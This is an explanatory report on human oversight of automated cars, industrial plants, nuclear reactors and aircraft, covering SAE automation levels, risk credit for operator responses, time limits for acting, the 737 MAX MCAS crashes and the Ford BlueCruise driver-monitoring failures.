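# Human oversight of automated vehicles and critical infrastructure as a safety measure

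## What human supervisors of automated systems are meant to catch

In human oversight of an automated system, a machine does the work while a person watches, ready to correct it or take over. Car makers rely on this when they sell cars that steer themselves on motorways. Grid companies use automatic controls to balance supply and demand second by second but keep staff in a control room, and chemical and nuclear plants do much the same with temperatures and pressures. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts this as oversight if at least one person monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Someone who can stop the machine but cannot judge its output meets only part of that definition.

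Engineers distinguish two positions for the person. With a human in the loop, the system cannot carry out a given step until a person acts or approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* similarly distinguishes approving each decision from monitoring in real time. The two positions differ in practice when the person does nothing. If the supervisor dozes off, a system with a human in the loop has to wait, while one with a human on the loop keeps running without that safeguard.

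### Who watches the road, and who acts

The common vocabulary for automation in cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It defines six levels, from 0 to 5. The US road safety regulator uses them in all its publications and regulatory actions, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. The definitions are hard to read, and Kim (2026) objects that their language takes no account of readers outside the field, although the press and the public use the levels too. The levels differ mainly in who watches the road and who must act when the system fails.

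| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2: Partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3: Conditional automation | System, within set conditions | System | Driver, when asked |
| 4: High automation | System, within set conditions | System | System |
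| 5: Full automation | System, wherever a driver could cope | System | System |

The levels apply to whichever feature is running, so one car can operate at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in town. Whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel has little to do with the level. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving on certain highways, but it is still a Level 2 system, and the driver must watch the road at all times.

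A Level 2 driver supervises, which in SAE International's usage means watching both the road and the system and correcting mistakes without waiting for an alert. A Level 3 user does not have to watch anything and must only be "receptive", which SAE compares to hearing a fire alarm without having monitored it. When a Level 3 car reaches the limit of its abilities, it issues a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene") and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user resumes control. The user must also respond to failures that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre, whether or not the car issues a request. SAE does not expect the user to notice that a wing mirror has lost its glass, since the system can drive without the mirror.

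At Level 4, the person in the driver's seat is a passenger. The car must reach a minimal risk condition (a stable stop) without human help, and SAE allows it to delay a passenger's request to switch the automation off. The safety case therefore doesn't rely on the passenger, whereas it relies on a Level 2 driver to supervise the car and a Level 3 user to take over when asked.

All of this is on the market or close to it. In December, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that a driverless service had recently opened on the Las Vegas Strip and that Ford planned a hands-free system for a $28,350 electric pickup.

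### Who watches a plant or a grid

Refineries and power grids have layers of control. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, describes the usual hierarchy. Sensors and actuators interact directly with the physical process. Local controllers read the sensors and regulate a single process or production line. Above them, supervisory systems collect the readings and display them to operators, who monitor the process on screens rather than watching it directly.

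Automatic control makes continual small adjustments, while automatic protection shuts down or disconnects ("trips") equipment once a reading crosses a fixed limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* explains that reactor protection systems work this way. On a grid, relays disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, long before anyone in the control room could read the alarm.

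A plant operator stands between the control system and the safety system. *Using Alarm Management to Make Your Plant Safer* (2018), by the industrial safety consultancy exida, places the operator among the first layers of protection that stop an upset from growing. If the operator misses the upset, the safety system shuts the process down safely. These shutdowns are expensive, and exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) put the lost production at an oil refinery at over $1 million an hour in some cases. Plant operators therefore also have to prevent unnecessary shutdowns, a duty drivers rarely think about. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) bases much of its case for relying on people on their ability to recognise false alarms.

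A Level 2 driver has far fewer automatic backups than a chemical plant operator. The car may have automatic emergency braking, which SAE leaves out of its levels because it intervenes only for a moment, but it has no general equivalent of the trip, which shuts a plant down automatically. A chemical reactor can often be shut down in place, while a car in the fast lane first has to reach somewhere safe to stop.

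The NRC has drafted its own scale for artificial intelligence in nuclear plants, and its level numbers do not match SAE's. At the NRC's Level 2, "collaboration", algorithms recommend actions that could affect safety, and a human in the loop vets them and carries them out. At its Level 3, "operation", algorithms make the decisions and run equipment while a human on the loop supervises. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise infrastructure operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice them.

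### Four kinds of failure

The simplest thing for a supervisor to catch is a broken component, such as a failed radar in a car or a stuck valve in a plant. Automation can often report such a fault itself, but the amount of warning varies widely. In one of SAE's examples, a Level 3 car with a failed radar requests a takeover, slows down and keeps driving for several seconds. In another, a Level 1 steering aid loses its camera and displays a message as it switches off, so the driver must steer immediately.

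An automated system that is working properly can still fail in conditions it was not designed for. New asphalt may hide the lane markings on a road, or managers at a plant may switch to a raw material that the control model has never covered. The boundary of the design conditions is not always sharp. SAE describes a Level 3 system that handles a short gap in lane markings by using its map or following the car ahead, and requests a takeover only if the gap goes on too long. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a slower version of the problem in industrial AI models, called "drift", in which a model loses accuracy as new data diverge from its training data.

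Supervisors are also meant to catch wrong decisions made from good data. For example, cruise control may detect a stopped car and not brake, or maintenance software may receive accurate vibration readings and schedule a failing pump for repair a month too late. The failure to brake can be a design choice. The NTSB reports that the adaptive cruise control in Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E does not slow for stationary vehicles it has detected when the car is traveling above 65 mph. Ford chose this because the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a car at long range, and braking hard for a bridge endangers the traffic behind. At Level 2, the driver has to respond to the stopped vehicles that the system does not slow for.

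Finally, the automation may act on wrong data or settings. A car's stored map may hold an old speed limit, or a plant's controller may keep filling a tank because the gauge is stuck at half full. Cross-checking helps only to the extent that the rule for settling disagreements is right. The same Ford compares its map with the speed signs its camera reads and follows the camera when they differ, which helps when the map is old but not when the camera has misread the sign. People may also manipulate an AI system's data deliberately, which CISA and ASD's ACSC include among the risks.

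Broken parts and unfamiliar conditions often set off an alarm because an engineer anticipated them. A bad decision or a false reading usually does not, because the software detects no fault. To catch these errors, the supervisor needs evidence that did not come from the machine. A driver can look through the windscreen, but an operator in a control room may have only the same false readings that the controller acted on. The two agencies therefore recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. Automation thus leaves people to handle whatever its designers could not foresee, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called one of the "ironies of automation".

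### The steps of an intervention and the time they take

To catch a failure, a supervisor must respond to it as well as see it. The NRC studies human error with a method called IDHEAS-ECA, which breaks an operator's action into detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams. One person goes through the first four in order, and coordination adds time to any of them when several people share the job. After acting, the operator must still wait for the valve to close or the pressure to fall, and skill cannot shorten that wait.

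The time budget is the time between a takeover request or alarm and the moment when action comes too late. The basic test of any supervisory arrangement is an inequality:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < time budget

Suppose a storage tank will overflow ten minutes after its high-level alarm sounds. The operator takes one minute to notice the alarm among other work, three to check it against a second gauge and one to decide what to do. A colleague then takes two minutes to walk to the valve, which takes one minute to close. The full response takes eight minutes, so the tank does not overflow. If the colleague first spends three minutes looking for the right valve, the response takes eleven minutes and the tank overflows, even though everyone made the correct decision.

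Analysts sometimes account for the physical delay after an operator acts when they set the deadline for acting, rather than counting it as part of the time the response takes. One NRC analysis simulated a pressurised-water reactor to find the latest moment at which an operator could act and still satisfy the safety criteria. Only the human steps then had to fit before the deadline, and they did, with time to spare.

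The time people take to do a task varies, so a rigorous test estimates the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. The NRC funded the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to study ways of finding this probability. In a worked example about a confined space, the NRC compares a normal distribution of the time required with a fixed limit of 60 seconds. If responses averaged 45 seconds with a standard deviation of 10 (figures invented for illustration), the average response would finish with a quarter of the time left, but about 7 percent would come too late because the limit is only 1.5 standard deviations above the average.

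The time a supervisor has to respond varies by several orders of magnitude. A car at 70 mph covers some 31 metres a second, so an obstacle that comes into view 25 metres ahead leaves about 0.8 seconds. No training enables a person to respond that quickly, so oversight of such hazards means either looking ahead early enough to gain time or leaving the response to a machine. For a Level 3 takeover, SAE describes the time available as "at least several seconds". A tank with ten cubic metres to spare and a leak of two cubic metres an hour gives its operators five hours, enough to telephone a specialist and discuss the answer. However, slow failures are easy to overlook because the readings barely move, and hours can pass before anyone begins to respond.

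### Oversight as a risk-management measure

Calling human oversight a risk-management measure means that the person is part of a safeguard whose reliability can be estimated and tested, not just that a sensible person is present. Industrial alarms show the difference. *Getting the most from your safety alarms* (Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, 2016) quotes the definition of an alarm from ISA, an automation standards body, as a signal to the operator of a fault or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. The paper adds that a safety alarm also has a measure of performance, which is how much risk it can reduce.

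In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, applies the idea to the whole chain, which comprises the sensor, the alarm, the operator's response and the equipment the operator activates. A company may claim that a basic version of this safeguard cuts a risk by a factor of up to ten, which corresponds to a probability of failure on demand (the chance that a safeguard does not work when needed) of one in ten or worse. To claim more, it must treat the chain, including the person, as a safety instrumented system under a more demanding standard. HSE does not state what reliability to assign to the operator, and warns that methods for estimating it require expertise.

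Testing operators requires a precise description of their task. *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?* requires that both the action and the response time be defined, because a disproportionate share of process accidents involved responses that were wrong or too late. A plant can then run drills and count failures. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (2017) builds on earlier work on collecting such data to measure directly how often the human response fails.

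SAE International defines its driving automation levels by the role the design expects of the driver, not by what drivers actually do. A driver who neglects the road is still the driver under the taxonomy. Level 2 therefore means that somebody must be watching the road, but the SAE levels include no figure for how often anybody is.

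## How risk analysts put a number on a human response

Chemical engineers usually account for an operator's response with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates how often an accident will get past every safeguard. Several companies developed it internally and published their versions in 1997, according to *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026). British fuel depots adopted it after December 2005, when a petrol tank at Buncefield overflowed and the vapour exploded. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes how a task group then proposed LOPA for deciding how reliable a tank's overfill protection had to be.

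The calculation starts with an initiating event, which is whatever sets the accident in motion, and multiplies its frequency by the probability of failure on demand of each protection layer:

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

Suppose a tank fills past its intended level once every 10 years. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to stop the flow 1 time in 10. An automatic trip should then close the inlet valve, but it fails 1 time in 100.

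0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

The tank overflows once in 10,000 years on average. If the alarm sounds too late for anyone to act, the operator's failure probability rises from 0.1 to 1, and the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. This happens even though no equipment has broken and the alarm would still pass an inspection.

### Why the layers must be independent

Multiplying the probabilities works only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a single level sensor feeds both the alarm and the trip, and half of the trip's failures come from that sensor. Then 5 times in 1,000 the sensor reads low, the alarm stays silent and the trip does nothing. Including the small chance that the two layers fail for separate reasons, the probability that both fail is about 0.0055, compared with the 0.001 that multiplication gives. The tank now overflows about once in 1,800 years. If a fault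 in the shared sensor caused the overfilling, neither layer offers any protection.

For this reason, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the guidance that British regulators and industry wrote after Buncefield, allows no separate credit in a simple LOPA for a layer that shares a sensor, a valve or a human operator with another layer or with the initiating event. A more detailed analysis can credit partly independent layers, but the analyst must work out how they might fail together.

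People are harder to keep independent than sensors. In the same guidance, if someone performs a task weekly and has a 1 in 100 chance of making a particular error each time, the task produces 0.52 initiating events a year. The cautious approach then gives no credit for the same person responding to the alarm. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, explain that whatever caused the first error, such as fatigue or faulty instructions, may still be present when the alarm sounds.

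Adding a second person to check the work helps less than one might expect. The fuel storage guidance warns that the checker may trust an experienced colleague, and the colleague may take less care because someone else is checking. If the first worker tells the checker which valve to look at, the check can confirm that the valve is closed but not that it is the right valve.

### How much credit a person can earn

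Risk analysts usually assume that a human response fails 1 time in 10. HSE's *Control systems* gives this as the typical assumption for an operator in a well-designed system. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, lets analysts credit an ordinary alarm layer with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. The limit covers the whole layer, so a better sensor earns no extra credit.

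To claim more, a company must estimate the chance of human error in observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. Even then, the fuel storage guidance supports a second limit. It endorses a recommendation in EEMUA 191, an alarm handbook from an association of equipment users, that no function involving an operator's response should count as "SIL 2" or higher. SIL 2 is the grade for safety systems that cut a risk by more than a factor of 100. The recommendation comes from an older edition of the handbook than the current one, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

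For comparison, a table in the first LOPA textbook, published by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists a failure probability of 1 in 100 for a relief valve and 1 in 10 for an ordinary control system. An operator with good instructions and enough time therefore gets about as much credit as the plant's routine automation.

Bridges and his co-authors are consultants who think many companies are too reluctant to count on people, but their requirements for that credit, which draw on 2015 guidelines from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), are fairly strict. The plant must write a troubleshooting guide for each alarm and train everyone who might have to respond, including the staff who cover for illness. It must also keep data from drills or validate the response in another way. The consultants want operators to be able to finish within half the time the process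 takes to become dangerous, and that half should be more than 10 minutes for work out in the plant or more than 5 minutes for work done entirely from the control room.

Bridges and colleagues let a plant use the 1 in 10 figure on expert judgement alone if the operator has at least 15 minutes to respond, has explicit instructions, can act without help and can see whether the action is working. If any of these conditions is not met, the plant must calculate or measure the failure probability. In one of their examples, operators have more than an hour to switch storage tanks after a low-level alarm, but the response still needs a written guide and yearly practice to count as a protection layer.

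A worked example in the fuel storage guidance gives the operator much less time. Its tank is 20 metres high, holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 20 cubic metres a minute. The designers allow two minutes for the automatic trip to stop the flow, so they set the trip 8 centimetres below the top. They allow five minutes for the operator's response, so they set the alarm 20 centimetres below the trip. Under the consultants' screening rule, five minutes is too short to assume the 1 in 10 figure without further proof. To allow 15 minutes, the designers would have to lower the alarm another 40 centimetres and give up 200 cubic metres of storage, or 2 percent of the tank's capacity.

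A plant can realistically check a claim that operators fail no more than 1 time in 10. If they failed 1 time in 10, they would get through 29 drills in a row without a failure less than 5 percent of the time, so 29 successful drills in a row support the claim with 95 percent confidence. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100 takes 299 successful drills in a row of the same response, which few plants could run in a reasonable time. Operators may also fail less often in drills than in real events, because people who know an exercise is under way are already paying attention.

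### The nuclear time rules

Nuclear regulators first ask whether operators have enough time to act, and then how likely they are to make an error. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began looking for a time criterion in 1978, according to its *Item B-17*. At the time, some pressurised-water reactors relied on operators to switch the emergency cooling system by hand after a pipe break, from injecting fresh water to recirculating water. One plant later modified this changeover, leaving operators 11.3 minutes to act after a small break. In April 1997 the NRC found that the modification raised an "unreviewed safety question", meaning the company should have sought approval first.

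Many regulators now use a 30-minute convention. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says safety systems should start automatically for any fault that would need a response in less than about 30 minutes. ONR starts the clock when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. WENRA, the association of western European regulators, starts it at the initiating event, which leaves operators less time if the fault takes time to show. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

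Operators may still act during the half-hour, although the safety case must not depend on their actions. They can start a safety system early or try to restore one that has failed, but ONR expects the design to prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly.

ONR chose 30 minutes as a round number, on the premise that errors are most likely just after an event begins, when operators are under stress and face many alarms. Its guidance acknowledges that the figure was not derived from a systematic analysis of how long people need. Inspectors can accept less time for simple tasks, and ONR gives the example of a crane driver who is already concentrating on the load and only has to stop the crane. ONR considers older plants that cannot meet the convention case by case, and wants the owner to explain why automation is not reasonably practicable.

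American practice relies more on calculating times for each action. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1994) set the time requirements a design had to meet before its safety analysis could credit an operator's action. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants validate and track these times.

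For fires, the NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852) calls an action "feasible" if a crew completes it within the available time once in three attempts. To be "reliable", different crews must be able to repeat it under varying conditions with a high success rate. A demonstration rarely includes smoke, a locked door or a colleague who is at the far end of the site when the fire starts, so the plant needs extra time for such delays. In 2004, an expert panel found that doubling the demonstrated time would reasonably cover them. The NRC published this factor of two as an illustration but does not require it.

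### From time limits to error probabilities

A risk model needs the probability that people will get an action wrong, even when a time rule shows that the action fits its deadline. Human reliability analysis estimates this probability. In SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, the analyst starts with a failure probability of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies these figures by factors for eight influences on performance, including stress, training and the quality of procedures.

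The time available has a large effect. If operators have barely enough time to diagnose a fault, SPAR-H multiplies the probability of a diagnosis error by 10, and high stress doubles it again, to 0.2. Adding the probability of an action error, which stress doubles to 0.002, gives a total of about 0.2, twice the failure probability that LOPA normally assumes. If operators have more time than they need and over 30 minutes, the time factor falls from 10 to 0.1, which lowers the probability of a diagnosis error to 0.002 with stress still high. If they don't have enough time, the probability of failure is 1.

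The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, calculates the effect of time separately. It estimates Pc, the probability that people make an error at any stage of the response even with enough time, and Pt, the probability that they need more time than they have. The two combine as follows:

probability of failure = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

Estimating Pt requires knowing how much crews vary as well as how long they typically take. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes an older method, which subtracts the delay before the first cue from the total time window and compares the remainder with the median response time plus the time to carry out the action. Suppose that 12 minutes remain after the cue, half of crews work out what to do within 6 minutes, and the action takes 2 minutes. The typical crew then finishes in 8 minutes, with 4 to spare.

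But some crews are much slower. If diagnosis times follow a lognormal distribution (a curve with a long tail of slow responses) with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, about 15 percent of crews will miss the deadline. Extending the window to 16 minutes, twice what the typical crew needs, reduces that share to about 4.5 percent. With a Pc of 0.01, the overall probability of failure in this invented example falls from about 16 percent to 5.5 percent.

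Researchers have compared predictions from several of these methods, including SPAR-H, with the performance of real crews. In the International HRA Empirical Study, teams of analysts predicted how 14 crews would perform in a research simulator at Halden in Norway. One task was to isolate a steam generator with a burst tube. In the standard version, 1 of the 14 crews missed the time limit, and in a harder version, which hid some of the usual indications, 7 did. The analysts could often tell the harder tasks from the easier ones, but their probabilities for the same task could differ by a factor of ten or more, and they tended to be too optimistic about the hardest tasks. A later American study found that analysts using the same method also disagreed.

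Simulators cannot measure the smallest probabilities precisely either. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be almost 1 in 5 at 95 percent confidence. Both studies predate IDHEAS-ECA, so they do not test it directly. The estimates are probably more useful for identifying actions that need more time or a clearer display than for determining whether an operator fails once or three times in 100 attempts.

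### The 737 MAX and the pilots' response

When Boeing certified the 737 MAX, US guidance did not require the company to estimate the probability that pilots would respond wrongly to a fault. A manufacturer could assume that pilots would respond appropriately if it had designed the controls and warnings to minimise errors. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing applied this guidance to the aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

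MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. It activated in manual flight with the flaps up when either of two sensors showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and take "immediate action" to counter it. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting off the electric trim motor. Boeing therefore classed the failure as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", and the grade determined how strict the safety requirements were. The NTSB report does not specify how many seconds "immediate" means. According to a 2020 investigation by the US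 House transportation committee, federal guidelines were based on a response within four seconds, and a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

Boeing tested the failure with pilots in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop, but they did not get the other warnings that the same faulty sensor would set off.

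When a Lion Air crew took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, one angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement but did not fully correct the last few.

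On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a similar combination of warnings. They discussed the cutoff switches and apparently used them, as Boeing had assumed a crew would. But the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Shortly before the crash the electric trim was working again, which suggests the switches were no longer in the cutoff position. MCAS moved the stabiliser once more, and the aircraft dived.

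Another crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. After several unwanted movements, the captain cut off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. This shows that a crew could stop the failure, but one success doesn't justify assuming that every crew would do so in time.

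In LOPA terms, the pilots were not an independent layer. The faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off warnings that made the problem harder to diagnose, so the pilots were less likely to stop it. The NTSB said its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which other authorities were still investigating.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the warnings that could accompany a fault, to require the same of other manufacturers, and to alert foreign regulators. It also asked for validated methods of testing assumptions about pilots and rules requiring manufacturers to use them. The last two recommendations were to set standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which action to take first, and then to require their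 installation. In 2002, the FAA and industry had already reported in a joint study that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to depend much less on a quick response from pilots. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can overcome it by pulling on the column. The FAA also required new procedures and simulator training.

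That December, Congress passed a law barring the FAA from certifying new airliner designs, starting in December 2022, unless they have an alerting system that separates urgent warnings from less urgent messages. Congress later exempted the 737 MAX versions still awaiting certification. In return, Boeing must add another check on the sensor readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings, and retrofit both to the aircraft already in service.

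## Keeping a driver attentive while the car drives

The driver of a partially automated (Level 2) car may get no warning when the car makes a mistake, unlike a pilot whose control column shakes when something is wrong. The driver has to catch the car's mistakes by watching the road, even though nothing happens on most trips. Experiments since the 1940s have shown that people are bad at this kind of monitoring even when they try.

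### Why people stop watching

During the Second World War, radar operators searching for submarines missed more echoes the longer they sat at their screens. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. His volunteers watched a pointer that jumped once a second around a blank clock face. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice as far as usual, and the volunteer had to press a key. Volunteers missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour session, 26 percent in the second and 28 percent in the last.

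Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Most of it can set in within an hour on the motorway. Mackworth's volunteers also got a signal every two and a half minutes on average, while a driver may go months without meeting a stopped car in a fast lane.

People miss hazards more often when hazards are rare. The NTSB's report on two fatal crashes of Fords using BlueCruise cites experiments in which people watched very short clips of road scenes. When half of the clips contained a hazard, viewers reached 80 percent accuracy after seeing a clip for 0.25 to 0.45 seconds, depending on their age. When only 1 clip in 100 did, viewers missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards.

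Complacency is a separate problem from lost vigilance, which can affect even someone trying hard to concentrate. A complacent supervisor checks less because the machine has usually been right. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When the gauges were their only task, they did well in both cases. Presumably, when they had other tasks, they directed their attention to where it seemed more useful.

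Dividing attention that way is fairly sensible, so it is hard to train people out of it. Suppose a car mishandles a stopped vehicle once every 50,000 miles (an invented figure). A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would wait about four years, on average, to see it happen. Until then, every trip would give the driver reason to think the car could manage alone.

### What drivers do when the car steers

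Studies on real roads have found that drivers use phones and other devices more in Level 2 cars than when they drive manually. According to the NTSB, which reviewed this research, drivers also look away from the road for longer, both on average and in their longest glances.

In a small study from 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, lent cars to drivers for about a month. By the end, people using a system that controlled both steering and speed were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. A later study from the same group compared two generations of one carmaker's system. Drivers engaged in considerably more non-driving activities while using the newer one, apparently supervising it less well because it could steer for longer without interruption.

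In an IIHS survey of owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent, depending on the brand. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more non-driving activities at the wheel.

There is some evidence that drivers respond to hazards more slowly, and crash more often, after longer glances away from the road. In a simulator experiment, William Horrey and Christopher Wickens introduced a hazard just after drivers looked back at the road, with about 2.5 seconds left before a collision. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. Looking away is not always dangerous, though, since drivers may save their longer glances for empty roads.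 The drivers in the experiment were also steering manually, so the results don't directly show how people respond when they also have to work out whether the car will deal with the hazard.

### From camera to alert

A driver monitoring system is meant to detect inattention before it becomes dangerous. It relies on signs that usually accompany attention, such as the direction of the driver's eyes or the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, because it cannot measure attention directly.

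The system in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E uses a camera on top of the steering column. Software estimates the driver's head position and gaze direction, then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument display behind the wheel, the central touchscreen, the side windows or the footwells. The system counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is in the windscreen zone.

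The driver gets a first alert after looking away from the windscreen for 5 continuous seconds. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, the alert is a message on that display, and a chime follows 3 seconds later if the driver still hasn't looked up. If the driver is looking anywhere else, the message and chime come together at 5 seconds. If the driver ignores these, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration. Finally, it brakes to 10 km/h if it detects the lane lines and has no vehicle ahead, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lines.

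Some carmakers add a lockout, which stops an inattentive driver from using the automation for a time. Tesla's system does this, as described below.

The weak point in Ford's sequence is that looking at the road for just 0.2 seconds resets the timer to zero. A driver who did this once every five seconds would never get an alert, despite looking away from the road 96 percent of the time.

The camera also checks only for distraction, not for drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness from variations in steering, but it works only when the driver is steering, so it cannot help when BlueCruise is on.

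### The BlueCruise crashes

On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered away.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, had seen the Honda and changed lanes. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the timer, and the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence.

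None of his glances at the screen in those five seconds was unusually long. All of them were under 2 seconds, the longest single glance that guidelines from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, recommend for in-car devices. The problem appears only when the glances are added up. The car had also alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 and possibly 8 seconds. Adding these to the final 4 seconds, the NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. (Most of the first long look came slightly earlier, so the period is really closer to 35 seconds.)

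The second alert came when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and in plain view. The driver evidently looked back at the road in response, because the system recorded no further warning, but three seconds later he was looking mostly at the screen again. He had owned the car from new, driven it almost 12,000 miles and understood what BlueCruise could and could not do. The NTSB attributed his inattention to overreliance on the automation.

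The Philadelphia crash happened a week later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3. Another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a car standing in the left lane of Interstate 95 and pushed it into a second car. The drivers of those two cars died. The system recorded that the Ford driver was looking forward for the last five seconds before the crash, but it counted looking at an object in her line of sight as attention to the road.

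She had also been drinking. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and thought cannabis might have made the impairment worse. The car was travelling at 71 to 72 mph in a work zone with a speed limit of 45. At that speed the stopped car could have been visible for about 5 seconds, rather than almost 8 at the speed limit, and a car that swerved in front of her may have shortened that time further.

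Drunk drivers also hit stopped cars when they steer the car themselves, so it is hard to know how much BlueCruise contributed to the Philadelphia crash. The San Antonio crash is a clearer test of the monitoring system because police saw no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated. The camera tracked his gaze well enough, but the rule that turned those measurements into an attention rating failed.

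The NTSB asked NHTSA to require monitoring systems that warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at something in front of it, and time their alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. It asked Ford to make the same changes in new cars, keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and tighten the limits on speeding. It also repeated its call for all new cars to detect alcohol impairment.

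Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. The board therefore also recommends that cars with Level 2 systems automatically notify their makers of serious crashes, and record whether the automation was on and what alerts it gave.

Ford replied that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents", according to Noble in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*. In San Antonio, however, the driver who had been drinking was in the stopped Honda. Ford promised to seriously consider the recommendations and said that from version 1.4 BlueCruise works only with emergency braking enabled. That requirement would not have changed either outcome, because emergency braking was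 already on in both cars and did not activate. The board concluded that the crashes would still have happened with an updated version of BlueCruise, as CBT News reported.

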